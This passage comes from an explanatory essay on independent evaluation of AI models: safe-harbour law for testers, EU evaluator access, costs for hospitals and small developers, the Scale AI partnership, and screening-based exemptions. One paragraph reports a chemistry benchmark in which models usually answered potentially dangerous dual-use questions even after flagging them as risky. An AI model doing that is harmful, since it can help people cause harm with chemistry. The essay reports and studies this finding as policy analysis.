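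More than a hundred researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the idea, but in October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from the law against breaking digital locks for people who test generative AI. It reasoned that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. Longpre and a larger group returned to the subject in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard reports of flaws and a shared centre to pass them on to every affected developer.

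The EU's Code of Practice has gone furthest. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. Small developers can ask the EU's AI Office for help meeting these duties.

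This is both a safe harbour and a subsidy, but whom it covers depends on what counts as "adequate". Each developer publishes its own criteria for choosing evaluators, so it could set them high enough to exclude most academics. Charnock and colleagues similarly object that the Code promises "appropriate" access without saying what an evaluator should get. They define three levels of access, from querying the model with very little background information to full access to its inner workings. The Code is also voluntary. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, although anyone can test the models that Meta has released for download.

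### What a hospital or a journalist can find out

A small business choosing an AI system can learn a fair amount for free by reading system cards, METR's reports and the public rankings from Artificial Analysis, Vals AI and Arena. These are useful for ruling out a bad model, but a clinic can't learn from them whether the model will misread its discharge letters.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that this gap affects most of the economy. It cites a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business. Those organisations need to know how a system affects their own work, staff and customers, but the new US laws focus mainly on frontier models and catastrophes.

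The developer has part of that evidence, because it knows how it trained and tested the model. The rest has to come from where people use the system, and often nobody collects it. Even a state government can struggle to get what it needs, and a small hospital would have much less bargaining power. The paper describes how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for that data, the agency failed to supply it in a complete, credible and timely form.

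A hospital can test a system on its own records. Suppose it runs 500 old cases and two doctors each spend ten minutes checking every answer. That takes about 167 hours, or $33,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. A group of fifty hospitals could share the cost for under $700 each, though the result might not hold for hospitals with very different patients. A rural clinic paying alone would probably skip the test.

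Large customers can get around some of these limits by paying Artificial Analysis for private tests or licensing Vals AI's larger question set. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a public partnership that gives American federal agencies guidance and hands-on testing in real government work. The agency in charge didn't answer when FedScoop asked whether it would publish the assessments. If it published them, a small town that wanted to use the same model could read them for free.

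A journalist can usually read an evaluator's conclusion but has trouble checking it. Rerunning a large index can cost thousands of dollars, which is a lot for a single article, and journalists can't pay to see redacted passages.

*Key Institutional Considerations* would give different readers different versions of the same evaluation:

- The assessed company and the body that licenses evaluators would get everything.
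- An organisation that uses the model would get the findings about its own use, without the developer's trade secrets.
- Policymakers and standards bodies would get anonymous results combined from many evaluations.
- The public would get those combined results and a statement of what the evaluator tested, what it concluded and what it couldn't determine.

This would help the hospital a lot if someone had evaluated its system. A journalist investigating the hospital would still have only the public statement and some averages. That may be enough to ask a good question, especially if the statement has to list which evidence the developer withheld.

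### The American attempt to open testing to everyone

In February 2025, the US government tried to extend testing beyond the largest developers. It chose Scale AI, a company that mainly supplies data for training AI, as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models for what was then the US AI Safety Institute. Until then, the institute's voluntary testing had been with large companies, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

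Under the plan, the institute and Scale AI would develop the tests together, and Scale AI would run them. Scale AI promised that "model builders of all sizes" could have a model tested once and then choose to share the result with government institutes around the world. It compared the tests to college readiness exams. The plan was appealing because governments would avoid the expense of building their own testing facilities, and developers would avoid repeating similar tests in each country.

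The first benchmark from the partnership appeared in October 2026, about 20 months later, by which time the American institute had changed its name twice. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. The best were about 67% accurate, and models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous.

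That result is useful, but there is little public evidence that small developers have used the partnership to get their own models tested. A benchmark that Scale AI runs on the leading models barely helps a company with $10 million in revenue that wants a respected outsider to examine its product.

Price may not have been the only obstacle. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, and Scale AI's chief executive left to lead Meta's AI work. A small developer might hesitate to give an unreleased model to a company nearly half owned by a much larger competitor. Testing was also voluntary, so a developer had little reason to have its model tested unless customers or regulators asked for the result.

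Scale AI has since argued that the government should decide what it needs to know about the most serious risks and commission outside evaluators to find out. This would benefit Scale AI, which could sell the evaluations. The proposal would also solve the problem of who pays, but the government would then choose which models to evaluate, and it would probably start with the same large developers.

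### Making evaluations affordable for small developers

Fees that rise with a company's size are the simplest form of relief. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites the International Accord, an agreement on safety in clothing factories under which brands pay on a sliding scale. The EU AI Act calls for lower fees for small companies when an outside body has to check a high-risk AI system.

If a developer with $10 million in revenue paid 0.25% of it, the same share as the $600 million company, it would contribute $25,000. Others would have to pay the remaining $825,000 of an $850,000 evaluation, or $16.5 million for 20 such evaluations. A common fund could raise that $16.5 million by charging its 12 developers an extra 0.009% of their combined revenue. They might object to paying for future rivals, but the amount is tiny for them.

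A government could instead give small developers vouchers to spend on an evaluation. A $500,000 voucher would leave the small developer with $350,000 to pay, or 3.5% of its revenue. Vouchers are quick to introduce and let new evaluators compete for customers. But the developer could choose the most lenient evaluator, and while evaluators are scarce, higher prices would absorb some of the money. Making the voucher valid only with an assigned evaluator would stop developers from choosing a lenient one, but it wouldn't keep prices down.

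Shared test suites, built at public expense, save small developers money without moving the bill to their competitors. In July 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the US standards institute would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. This prevents developers from training on the questions, but it means the institute's staff have to run every test. The Federation of American Scientists wants a single clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. The summary of its proposal, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), says that safety claims rely "entirely" on developers' own evaluations and the vendors they select. METR's work on Chinese models shows that this is exaggerated, but it is nearly true for a small company that nobody has chosen to test.

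Singapore has focused on the organisations that use AI. In early 2025, its AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that matched 17 of them with 16 specialist testing firms, and later turned it into a continuing programme. The foundation also gives away testing software. This approach suits the hospital's problem because the tester examines the system where people use it, but it isn't designed to find out whether a new frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

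### Exempting small developers

The cheapest way to relieve small companies of audit costs is to exempt them, as Illinois does for those with annual revenue of $500 million or less. A developer near that limit then has some reason to stay under it, or to move revenue into another firm, to avoid having to buy an audit. Listed companies have the same incentive under American audit rules.

In May 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a much wider exemption from the auditor's attestation, covering companies with less than $2 billion in publicly held shares (Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*, 2026). The Commission estimates that this would exempt 80.8% of listed companies, which account for only 6.5% of the total value of publicly held shares (Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*).

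Those numbers make the exemption easier to defend, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. But a small developer can cause harm far greater than its value. Its revenue depends on how many people pay for its model and doesn't measure what the model can do. A company of thirty people could download a powerful model, train it further on virology and release the result for free. Because it would have almost no revenue, it wouldn't need an audit in Illinois.

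Small developers have the least money for an evaluation and, for the worst accidents, the weakest financial reason to buy one. Liability would restrain them very little, because a small developer would go bankrupt after paying a tiny fraction of the damages from a major accident.

It would be better to base the exemption on what a model can do. A public body or common fund could give every new model a cheap screening test and pay for a full evaluation of the few that do worryingly well. If 100 small developers each release a model and screening costs $20,000 per model, screening them all costs $2 million. If five then need a full evaluation at $850,000 each, the total is $6.25 million, compared with $85 million for evaluating all 100 in full.

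Epoch AI's experience with larger budgets suggests that a cheap test will sometimes miss a dangerous ability, so the threshold for a full evaluation should be low. Screening should also cover specialised abilities, because a virology model might do badly on a general exam. A developer that plans to release its model for download should have to wait for the result, since it can't take the model back afterwards.
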